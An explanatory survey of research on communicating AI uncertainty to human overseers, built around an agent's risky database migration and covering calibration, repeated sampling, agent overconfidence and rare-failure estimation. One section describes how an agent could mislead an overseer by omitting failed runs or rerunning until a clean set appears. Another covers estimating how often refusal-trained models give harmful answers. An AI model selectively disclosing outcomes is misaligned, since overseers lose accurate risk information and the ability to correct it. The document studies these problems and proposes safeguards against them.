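In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) tested charts of an AI's uncertainty in two online experiments. In each trial, participants read a description of a person, taken from student, census or credit data, and chose between two answers, such as whether a student would pass or fail. They then rated their confidence and learned the correct answer.

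The first experiment had 445 participants. Those who saw the AI's prediction were much more accurate than those who worked alone, and those who also saw its uncertainty were slightly more accurate than those who saw only the prediction. This second improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Seeing the uncertainty also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. However, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty did better than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw just its prediction.

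The second experiment, with 600 participants, compared ways of showing the uncertainty. Participants saw either a single probability or a distribution of probabilities, on either a dial-like needle or a dotplot. Neither difference had a measurable effect on accuracy or on how well confidence matched accuracy.

This doesn't show that the format of an AI's report is unimportant. The distribution showed how much the AI's probability changed when the researchers slightly altered the data about a person 100 times, so it was a spread of probabilities, not of outcomes such as finishing times. The task also gave people little reason to use it. When there are two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, someone relying on the AI only needs to know which answer is more likely. An overseer with a 2% threshold needs much more precise information.

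Marusich and colleagues describe the AI's uncertainty as well calibrated, but their check does not show that, for example, predictions made with 70% confidence were right 70% of the time. They used the known answers to calculate a Brier score for each case and found that scores below about 0.25 corresponded to correct predictions. That is almost guaranteed, because giving the correct answer a probability above 50% always produces a score below 0.5², or 0.25. Still, the uncertainty must have contained some useful information if it caused the improvement in the first experiment.

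A chart of an AI's uncertainty confused the hospital staff it was meant to help. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a scheduling tool with 12 ward managers or their assistants and 4 nurses. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed the forecast as a line. Another added a shaded band covering 95% of the expected values, with a note on how to read it. A third also compared past forecasts with what had happened.

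On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.00 with the line alone, 3.94 with the band, and 4.44 with both the band and the past forecasts. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant. Everyone saw the third version last, so practice may have contributed to its score.

Most people had trouble reading the band, so their lower confidence was not clearly a reasonable response to the forecasts' uncertainty. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, based on how many of the days people named were correct and how many of the correct days they named. Scores were between 0.94 and 0.96 in all versions for questions about which days needed action, but between 0.28 and 0.50 for questions about which days were most or least uncertain. Many people looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even after reading the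 note. Confidence was also not significantly related to how well people answered the questions that all versions shared, so the drop in confidence is not evidence that decisions got better or worse.

Some participants also did not see how to use the information. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" But another said high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to schedule extra staff. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend replacing the bands with simpler signals, such as written warnings or colours for levels of risk.

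The study did not test charts of individual outcomes, but such charts might make the next step clearer. For example, a dotplot could show 20 equally likely values for the number of nurses a shift will need, with a line at the number on duty. If three dots lie above the line, the planner can see that the chance of a shortage is 15% and judge whether one more nurse would be enough.

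## What an AI's stated probabilities and sampled outcomes measure

When an AI assistant reports a "4% chance of destroying records" in a database migration, the 4% could be an estimate of how often similar migrations fail. It could also measure how likely the model is to write a certain word, or how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. An overseer will probably assume the first meaning. Similarly, 20 sampled accounts of a migration might come from 20 runs on a copy of the database, or the model might have written them all without running the migration.

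| Source | What it reflects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model is to write "yes" rather than "no" as its next word | Very little, but the developer needs access to the model's internal probabilities |
| Written probability | The figure the model tends to write when someone asks for one | A few words, or much more if the model investigates first |
| Agreement among repeated answers | How often the model gives the same answer to the same question | One full answer per repeat |
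| Repeated answer | One draw from the answers the model could give | One full answer |
| Repeated run in a test environment | What the agent does there, and how the environment responds | One full run, plus building and resetting the environment |
| Imagined consequence | What the model tends to write when someone asks how an action might go | A short text |

### Turning a model's output into a number

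Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. A developer can show a model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. For the migration, the developer could ask "Will this destroy records?" and report the probability of "yes". This is the probability that the model's next word is "yes", and it matches the chance of data loss only if training has calibrated it.

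*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theory of when a model's sampled answers should be calibrated by meaning. If 70% of the samples give the same answer, in whatever words, that answer should be right about 70% of the time. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and the usual score for these predictions is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving each token its true probability. The theory predicts that this training will also calibrate the sampled answers on questions like those in the training data, but only if the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer.

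Agents seldom meet these conditions. Most go through further training that rewards good results, and they reason at length before they answer. According to the theory, either can break calibration, though a model may still stay calibrated. Reasoning can break it because a model may be unable to predict what answer it will reach before it has worked through the question.

Reasoning can reverse what a token probability indicates about whether an answer is correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning first. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability for the answer's tokens predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when it was on. A warning system built for one setting could therefore give false reassurance in the other.

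Asking the model to write a probability is simpler and works with any model. However, the figure is itself sampled text, so the same agent might write "4%" once and "10%" the next time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and averaged ten written figures per question. Agreement among repeated answers had a correlation of 0.31 with whether the most common answer was right, compared with 0.21 for the averaged written figures and 0.19 for the probability of "True". With only 50 questions, those differences could easily be chance. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model produced a usable written figure for only 3.

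A combination of the measures differed from the model's actual accuracy by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 30 to 39 points for each measure alone.

### Three kinds of sample

A developer can collect repeated answers by asking a model the same question in separate conversations, with some randomness in how it chooses tokens. The answers show how much the model's responses vary, but the model never accesses the database it is asked about.

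Repeated runs on a test copy can reveal facts that the model may not have considered, such as the script stopping halfway through a very large table. But a copy can differ from the live database, for example because no other program is writing to the copy. Runs are also slow. In the coding experiments described below, one attempt at a task took up to about 15 minutes, so 20 attempts in a row could take five hours.

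Imagining the consequences takes much less work, and it may be the only option if no test copy exists. But the samples include only failures that the model anticipates. If the model writes all 20 accounts in one response, they are also not independent draws, because earlier accounts can influence later ones. The model might include exactly one disaster because that seems right for a list of 20.

### How 20 runs can share one mistake

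Suppose the customer table has a column called "archived". The agent thinks it marks old duplicates that are safe to delete, and its migration script deletes them. There is a 3% chance that the column actually marks closed accounts, in which case the migration is certain to destroy records the company must keep. If the agent has read the column correctly, there is still a 1% chance that a dropped connection will ruin records the company needs. The total risk is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 4%.

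The agent then imagines 20 runs. They all assume the same reading of the column, so only the connection can fail in them. The chance that all 20 imagined runs succeed is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, whether or not the agent read the column correctly.

Drawing more samples makes the report more misleading. Among 2,000 imagined runs, about 20 would fail, giving the overseer a precise estimate of 1%. Because this is below the 2% decision threshold, the overseer would approve and lose about an hour on average. The samples measure how much the results vary if the agent's assumption is true, but they contain no information about whether the assumption is true.

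The agent could fix this by assuming the other meaning of the column in 3% of its samples, but it would first have to suspect it might be wrong. It could also state its assumption next to the samples: "I have assumed that 'archived' marks duplicates. If it marks closed accounts, this will delete them." The overseer may know immediately whether the assumption is right.

Real runs on a faithful copy could expose the mistake, and one run would be enough because the script would delete the closed accounts every time. But someone has to notice the deletions, and an agent that judges the results with the same misreading would report "duplicates removed" 20 times. A check that does not rely on the agent's reading, such as running the company's billing program on the copy afterwards, would be more likely to catch the mistake.

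Having the agent reread the database's structure before each run would help with careless slips, which it might make in one run and avoid in the next. It would help much less if the column's name is misleading, because the agent could misinterpret it the same way every time.

### How often models repeat an error

Models do repeat errors in this way when they answer questions. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. It counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong default answer. Larger models made far fewer other errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

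The researchers then tested ways of detecting errors and measured each by its AUROC, which here is the chance that the method rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A method based on disagreement among samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on ordinary errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. That failure is almost inevitable, since self-consistent errors by definition come with no disagreement. The probability of "True" scored 0.53 to 0.75 on the same errors. This result is more informative because it shows a signal, though a weak one, that repeated answers missed.

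Ding measured how far people can trust strong agreement among sampled answers. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computing course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. On the science questions, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The majority answer was therefore right 52% of the time when agreement was high, compared with 48% overall. Answers from the cheaper gpt-4.1-mini reached 80% agreement less often, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of those cases.

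A smaller check on three Claude models used ten samples for each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, versus 20% for the less expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exact rates may not apply to current agents, because these models are no longer the strongest and a few of the questions seem to have ambiguous or mistaken answer keys.

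Althoubi's experiments suggest one cause. Since Qwen3 can reason or not with the same parameters, any difference between the two settings must come from the reasoning. The experiment measured the probability that two wrong answers to a problem coincide. If a model gives n wrong answers, and n_a of them are answer a, this is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For example, if all eight samples are wrong, with six giving one answer and two giving another, then C = (6 × 5 + 2 × 1)/(8 × 7) = 57%. If all eight are different, C is 0.

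Wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of questions and two sizes of model, and the median increase was 13 percentage points. On one set of mathematics problems, the rate for the larger model rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also prevented many errors, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. If agents behave similarly, an overseer of a reasoning agent will face fewer mistakes, but repeated samples will be less likely to reveal each one.

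A second model might catch errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for a larger Llama model, and that adding information from a second model improved their detectors. Ding found much more overlap. Of 14 science questions that both gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10, while their general preferences among the options would predict about 5. However, Ding's questions had only three wrong options each, and a faulty answer key would make every good model look wrong in the same way. Still, if two models have read the same misleading column name, their answers are not independent.

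### Can a model describe its own range of answers?

Drawing 20 samples takes time, and an overseer has to read them. It would be simpler if the agent could summarise the answers it would give if asked many times, such as "probably completed, but possibly a lost table or a long outage". *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to test whether such summaries accurately reflect the model's range of answers.

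Their metric works like a fill-in-the-blank exercise:

1. The model answers a question 50 times, and separately writes a summary of its possible answers.
2. The researchers take another of the model's answers and hide one word.
3. A second model, the judge, predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading only the summary.
4. The score is the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities, averaged over many words, answers and questions. Lower is better.

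One example asks who the first Australian prime minister was, and the hidden word is the surname after "Edmund". A judge given the summary assigns "Barton" a probability of 70%, while one given the samples assigns it 78%. The summary therefore preserves most of the information but slightly understates how often the model outputs "Barton". A summary that left out the alternatives or invented new ones would produce a larger difference.

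To check the metric against human judgment, the researchers showed people ten sampled answers and two summaries for each of 200 trivia questions, and asked which summary was better. Five people judged each pair. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the metric's agreement with the majority was 0.69, close to the 0.72 agreement among the people. But people found it difficult to choose between a good summary of all the answers and the model's single default answer, and their agreement on those pairs was only 0.44.

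Kirchhof and colleagues then tested 20 models, including Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, on three sets of factual questions. Asking a model to list its possible answers usually gave a worse score than its default answer, and so did asking it to reason first. For Qwen2.5 72B, the scores (multiplied by 1,000; lower is better) were 91 for the default answer, 94 for a list and 96 for a list after reasoning. Models trained to reason did no better, and neither did fine-tuned models. But when Qwen2.5 72B was given 20 of its own sampled answers to summarize, the summaries scored 84. In a separate comparison, summaries made this way were about as good as summaries people wrote from the same kind of samples.

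The default answer is hard to beat partly because Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time for half of the questions, and a single answer summarizes those samples perfectly. The lists were inaccurate because they added possibilities. In 36% of cases, Qwen2.5 72B listed several answers after reasoning, although its samples contained only one.

An agent that writes "this could also cause an outage" without drawing samples may therefore be naming a plausible problem that has little to do with its own predictions. In these tests, sampling and then summarising took 4.5 seconds, while a single answer took 1.6 seconds. Both are short compared with the time needed to restore a database. The tests used short factual questions and fairly old models, so the results for an agent's actions could differ.

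The metric also measures only faithfulness to the model. If 20 runs share a misreading of the "archived" column, an accurate summary of them will repeat it and still score very well. The metric does not account for length either. The researchers note that pasting in all 50 answers would probably score best, though few overseers would want to read them.

### Agents' estimates of their own success

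An agent can also estimate whether it will succeed at a whole task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to real software.

One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second copy could read the task and the existing code. During the attempt, it saw the steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished changes. It could not run tests. The table gives the average estimates.

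| When the model made its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the attempt, with instructions to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

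After the attempt, Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate of its chance of success was 77%, but it succeeded only 22% of the time. The other two models' estimates were also far too high. Only Claude's average late in the attempt, 17%, was below the actual success rate.

Claude's confidence fell during the attempt by about as much when it succeeded as when it failed, so the drop was not a useful warning. An overseer who stopped Claude whenever its estimate dropped would have stopped nearly every attempt, including successful ones.

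Seeing the finished code did not help either. Estimates made before the attempt had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for those made afterwards. The differences were not statistically significant, but they were in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the model's estimates. In one task, the reviewing copy gave a neat one-line fix an 85% chance of success, but the fix failed. A copy instructed to find bugs had given it 25%, after it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

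Looking for bugs raised the cost of an estimate from $0.23 to $0.52. It lowered all three models' confidence, but GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally for good and bad work. A simple statistical correction to that model's original estimates calibrated them better than the search for bugs did. Such a correction can make estimates right on average, as can some kinds of training, but it doesn't change their order.

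Agreement among the three models was misleading too. Before the attempts, all three made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those predictions were right. When told to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

The study is small, with as few as 22 successes for one model, and newer models may judge themselves more accurately. It also measured whether the code passed its tests, not whether it did damage. An agent could be overconfident about finishing its work but reasonably accurate about rare disasters, or the reverse.

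### Forecasting outside events

AI systems are much better at forecasting events in the wider world. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI bots with professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

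A system that can forecast world events might still misjudge its own code. One reason is that in a forecasting tournament, other people have already written the question and specified what counts as a yes. An agent preparing to run a migration has to think of the possible failures itself, and nobody will ask it whether "archived" marks closed accounts.

An agent's errors can also affect the outcome it is forecasting, whereas a bot's misunderstanding of an election doesn't change the election. An agent that misunderstands a database can write a harmful script and then judge it safe because of the same misunderstanding. The risk is therefore highest in the cases where the agent's forecast is least reliable.

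Polls, prices and news reports also provide evidence about public events, while the facts that decide a migration may exist only in one company's database. And the professionals nearly tied with a selected team of the ten best bots, not with a single model asked for a probability. When Wilson combined all 274 bots instead, the professionals led by 12 points. The bots' makers have experimented with different models and research methods, which Metaculus' *FutureEval* covers in detail.

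The timing fits this explanation, since bots were already forecasting nearly as well as the professionals in the spring 2026 tournament, which began in January, and the programming study appeared in February. However, the tournament and the study used different systems and tasks, and no experiment has had the same system forecast both world events and the results of its own actions.

A company could make the second task more like the first by giving a separate forecasting system a precise question, the records of past migrations and direct access to the database's documentation. If the forecaster gets only the agent's description of the database, its forecast will repeat the agent's misreading of the "archived" column.

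## How many sampled outcomes it takes to show a rare failure

An agent can sample 20 outcomes of the migration fairly from an accurate forecast and still show the overseer no failures. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 4% risk of failure and 20 runs, that is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, this must be 0.05 or less, so the agent needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs, or about 3/p when p is small.

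| Chance of failure per run | Chance that 20 runs show no failure | Runs needed for a 95% chance of showing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 4% | 44% | 74 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 29,956 |

Most of these numbers are far larger than the samples people draw when they can stop whenever they like. Even a sample that includes one failure may lead to the wrong decision. About a fifth of sets of 74 runs would contain one failure or none, an observed failure rate of at most 1.4%. An overseer who treated that rate as the true risk would approve, because it is below the 2% decision threshold. With 300 runs, 96% of sets would show a failure rate above 2%.

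### Right on average, wrong for most overseers

The next table lists every possible result of 20 runs for a migration with a 4% risk and one with a 1% risk.

| Failures in 20 runs | Risk the set suggests | How often, if the risk is 4% | How often, if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 44% | 82% |
| 1 | 5% | 37% | 17% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 15% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 or more | 20% or more | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

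Over many sets of runs, the observed failure rates average exactly the true risks of 4% and 1%, but each overseer sees only one set. At a 1% risk, 82% of overseers would see no failures and the rest would see a rate of at least 5%. These few overestimates are large enough to offset the sets with no failures, so the average is still correct. At a 4% risk, no failures is still the most common result, although a small majority of overseers would see a rate that is too high. If each set had 16 runs or fewer, most overseers would see no failures even at the 4% risk.

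At a 4% risk, an overseer who trusts the set will wrongly approve 44% of requests, losing 0.44 hours per request on average. At a 1% risk, they will wrongly refuse 18% of requests and forgo 0.09 hours per request on average. If many requests are alike, keeping a running count would help, since 50 sets of 20 add up to 1,000 runs.

### What 20 successes rule out

If all 20 runs succeed, the risk of failure could still be substantial. A common upper limit, taken from a 95% confidence interval, is the risk p at which n runs would have only a 5% chance of all succeeding. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 14% for 20 runs. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simpler version, 3/n, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They give it for more than 30 cases, and for 20 it gives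 15%, which is slightly too high.

It would take 149 successes in a row to bring the limit below 2%. But the limit is not a best estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using it out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. An overseer who treated 14% as the risk would refuse the migration, even if nearly all such migrations were safe. The paper recommends combining the new results with what people already know. If 1 of 100 comparable migrations had failed before, adding 20 successes would give 1 in 120, or 0.8%, and the overseer should approve.

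Without such records, the answer depends on the starting assumption, and the paper points out that supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose 30 runs have all succeeded. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimated risk is 1/32, or 3.1%, and the overseer should refuse. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, so the estimate is 0.5/31, or 1.6%, and the overseer should approve.

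### Four ways to make the failure visible

| Remedy | What the overseer would see |
|---|---|
| More samples in a compact display | A grid of 300 squares, about 12 of them red |
| Fixed quantiles | 25 outcomes, exactly one of which destroys records |
| Bad outcomes with weights | 5 successes labelled 19.2% each and 5 different failures labelled 0.8% each |
| A stated probability beside examples | "4% chance of destroying records", with one account of a success and two of failures |

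More samples take more time. Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to use a script that saves one hour. If each test run takes 15 minutes, 300 runs in a row take 75 hours. Running them in parallel is faster but does not reduce the computing cost. Imagined outcomes cost less, but drawing more of them does not expose an error they all share. A grid also does not show what each failure would involve unless the overseer can open a square and read it.

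With **fixed quantiles**, as in a quantile dotplot, chance doesn't affect which outcomes the overseer sees. The agent divides the probability into n equal slices and shows the middle outcome of each, so a failure appears only if its probability is more than half a slice, or 1/(2n). With 20 slices the cut-off is 2.5%, so the overseer would never see a 2.4% risk, even though it is above the 2% threshold for refusing. With 25 slices the cut-off is 2%, so the overseer should refuse if any failure appears. Disasters rarer than the cut-off never appear, and the agent must know the probabilities first, as with a complete deck of cards.

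With **weighted bad outcomes**, an agent can show several kinds of failure in a short list. It includes more failures than would occur by chance and labels each outcome with its share of the probability. A developer can find these failures with importance sampling, which draws outcomes from an altered process that fails more often. Each outcome's weight is proportional to its probability under the real process divided by its probability under the altered one.

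Suppose the only danger is a dropped connection, which happens in 4% of real runs, and testers cause one in half of their runs. Each failure then counts as 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 of a failure. If 10 of 20 test runs fail, the estimate is 10 × 0.08/20 = 4%. Its standard error is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 points for 20 ordinary runs.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied this to rare failures in models trained to refuse harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it answered each once with its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

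The researchers made failures more common by shifting the model's internal activations towards compliance. They then used token probabilities to calculate how likely each answer was under the original and altered versions, and weighted the answers accordingly. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000. At that risk, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures 95% of the time.

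This method needs access to the model's weights, which customers of closed models don't have. It also relies on another model to classify answers as harmful, so that model's errors affect the estimate. An estimate may apply only to one wording of a request, because a harmless-looking rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

Importance sampling can also give badly wrong estimates if the altered process produces one kind of failure too rarely, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose the real migration has a 3% risk of losing invoices and a 1% risk of losing customer orders. The altered version loses invoices half the time but loses orders only once in 1,000 runs. Each lost order then has a weight of 0.01/0.001 = 10. In 98% of sets of 20 runs, no run loses orders and the estimate is around 3%. In the other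 2%, a single lost order adds 50 percentage points to the estimate.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures without altering the model. The method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals to group them by how close they seem to failure. It then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is right on average however the groups are formed, but poorly chosen groups make it vary more from run to run.

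They tested this on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, a rate they measured with over a million ordinary samples. With their budget of 14,336 samples, ordinary sampling would find no toxic stories 84% of the time. The best version of their method found none in 2.9% of trials, compared with 91% for random grouping. But its estimates were typically off by more than the risk itself, and it was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. For an agent, the equivalent would be to save test runs partway through and copy those that seem to be heading for a failure.

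Weights help only if overseers use them. Someone who sees five failures among ten accounts may feel the risk is 50%, much as people judging hurricane damage relied too heavily on a single line. Grouping the failures under the heading "4% in total" might reduce this error, though that is an inference from other displays.

A stated probability beside a few examples takes the least reading, but the agent has to estimate that probability. If the true failure rate is 4% and the agent estimates it by counting failures in 20 independent runs, it will report "0%" 44% of the time.

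Some specialised estimators also often return exactly zero for very rare outputs, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Several standard scores cannot handle an estimate of zero. One of them, the Itakura–Saito loss, is q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, where q is the true probability and p the estimate. If the truth is 4%, the loss is 1.61 for an estimate of 1%, 0.64 for 16%, and infinite for 0%. Parulekar and Liu propose a proper scoring rule that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates. In their tests, the best method depended on that choice, and methods that overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised very heavily.

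Deliberately overstating risks is not a safe general policy for the migration, though, because reporting a 1% risk as 4% leads the overseer to wrongly refuse the migration.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A developer might test an agent on 1,000 migration requests before customers send it 100,000. The riskiest request will probably not be in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such risks from how the highest probabilities of failure grow with the number of requests:

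1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier requests.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests with a higher score.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the risk of the riskiest of n requests.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Suppose 1 migration request in 100 has a risk of at least 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has a risk of at least 0.1%. On the line, −ln p shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in requests. The forecast is therefore 0.56% for 1 request in 10,000 and 2.1% for 1 in 100,000. The developer would learn that some customer will probably send a request above the 2% threshold, although no request in the test came close.

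Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, that chance is 63%.

The researchers tested the method mainly on attempts to get Claude models from 2024 to give instructions for 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

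Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute but misses other wordings. Angell and colleagues used their weighted estimates instead and predicted the worst risks among new queries well, but there were only about twice as many new queries as test queries.

The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test requests come from the same distribution as later requests. Jones and colleagues checked the method over at most three orders of magnitude. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method can fail even when the distribution is the same. If the most dangerous kind of request is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other kinds. For example, if the address is unconfirmed in 1 request in 5,000, a test of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance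 of including none of these cases, while a test of 100,000 would include about 20.

This seems to matter in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast how likely models were to begin a reply with an offensive word. Their worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models.

### Choosing which samples to show

An agent that chooses which outcomes to show can mislead an overseer without inventing any. If it runs the migration 25 times and leaves out the worst 5 results, it can show 20 successes more than 99.9% of the time. It could also run sets of 20 until one contains no failures, which takes 2.3 sets on average. An agent might also select outcomes unintentionally, for example by discarding crashed runs as invalid when the crash itself destroys the records.

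*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 414 students on how people respond to selected evidence. One student, the sender, knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw several balls drawn from it. The sender could show some of these balls to another student, the receiver, who estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when this estimate was higher, whatever the urn's colour. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one.

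If the sender has only one ball and it is an A, the probability that the urn is red is 0.45/0.55, or 82%. Receivers' average estimate was also 82%. A sender with 50 balls can almost always find an A in either urn, so an A chosen purely to persuade is almost no evidence that the urn is red, and the estimate should be close to 50%. Receivers estimated 64%. Some senders avoided misleading people, so the best estimate was somewhat above 50%, but receivers' estimates were still about 10 points too high on average when senders showed one ball out of 50. When senders could show three balls, the correlation between receivers' estimates and the truth fell from 0.59 when senders had 3 balls to choose from to 0.15 when they had 50.

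These receivers knew how many balls the sender had seen, but an overseer may not know how many runs an agent made. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a theoretical paper, finds that evidence is less informative when the receiver can't check this number. However, the senders in the experiment were paid to persuade, and an agent might not have that aim, though one that developers reward for getting approvals could learn to behave similarly.

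| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent drawing, by software the agent does not control | Picking favourable outcomes | The agent's assumptions may still affect every sample |
| A number of draws fixed beforehand | Stopping or starting again to get a better set | The agent may make extra draws in private or dismiss failures as invalid |
| Disclosure of all draws | Leaving out failures | The overseer may not read them all, or be able to check that the list is complete |

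Requiring an agent to show 20 samples would achieve little by itself. Senders with 50 balls already showed nearly as many as the rules allowed, because they had plenty of favourable ones. Showing a larger share of the evidence can help. When senders had 10 balls, letting them show three instead of one raised the correlation between estimates and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62, but the same change made no significant difference when they had 50.

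Farina and colleagues suggest compressed summaries when readers have too little time for all the evidence, although these lose detail and someone has to verify them. Testing software could run the migration 300 times, log every run, including crashes, and report "12 of 300 runs destroyed records". It could then pick three of the 12 failures at random for the overseer to read. The overseer would still see a selection, but would know how it was chosen and how often the failure occurred in the test.

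## How overseers respond to an AI's uncertainty in experiments

An accurate probability or a fair set of samples helps only if overseers use it well. None of the experiments below gave some people an AI's stated probability and others sampled outcomes of the same risk. Two compared one sampled answer with several, and three varied how an AI expressed doubt about a single answer. Others studied people who approve or review an agent's actions, and one series of lottery experiments tested whether a warning works better before or after people experience safe outcomes. All of them show reactions that would affect either format.

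### Several answers instead of one

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) studied whether people trust an AI less when they can see that its answers vary. Their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question, such as who invented the lightbulb or how to keep a healthy work-life balance. They saw a single answer from GPT-4, a set of ten answers, and a set of ten with similar sentences highlighted in matching colours.

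Trust, workload and how human the AI seemed did not change significantly. The study could easily have missed a small effect, because with 19 people, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. The researchers suggest that people may not have read the ten answers closely, which would explain why the workload seemed no heavier.

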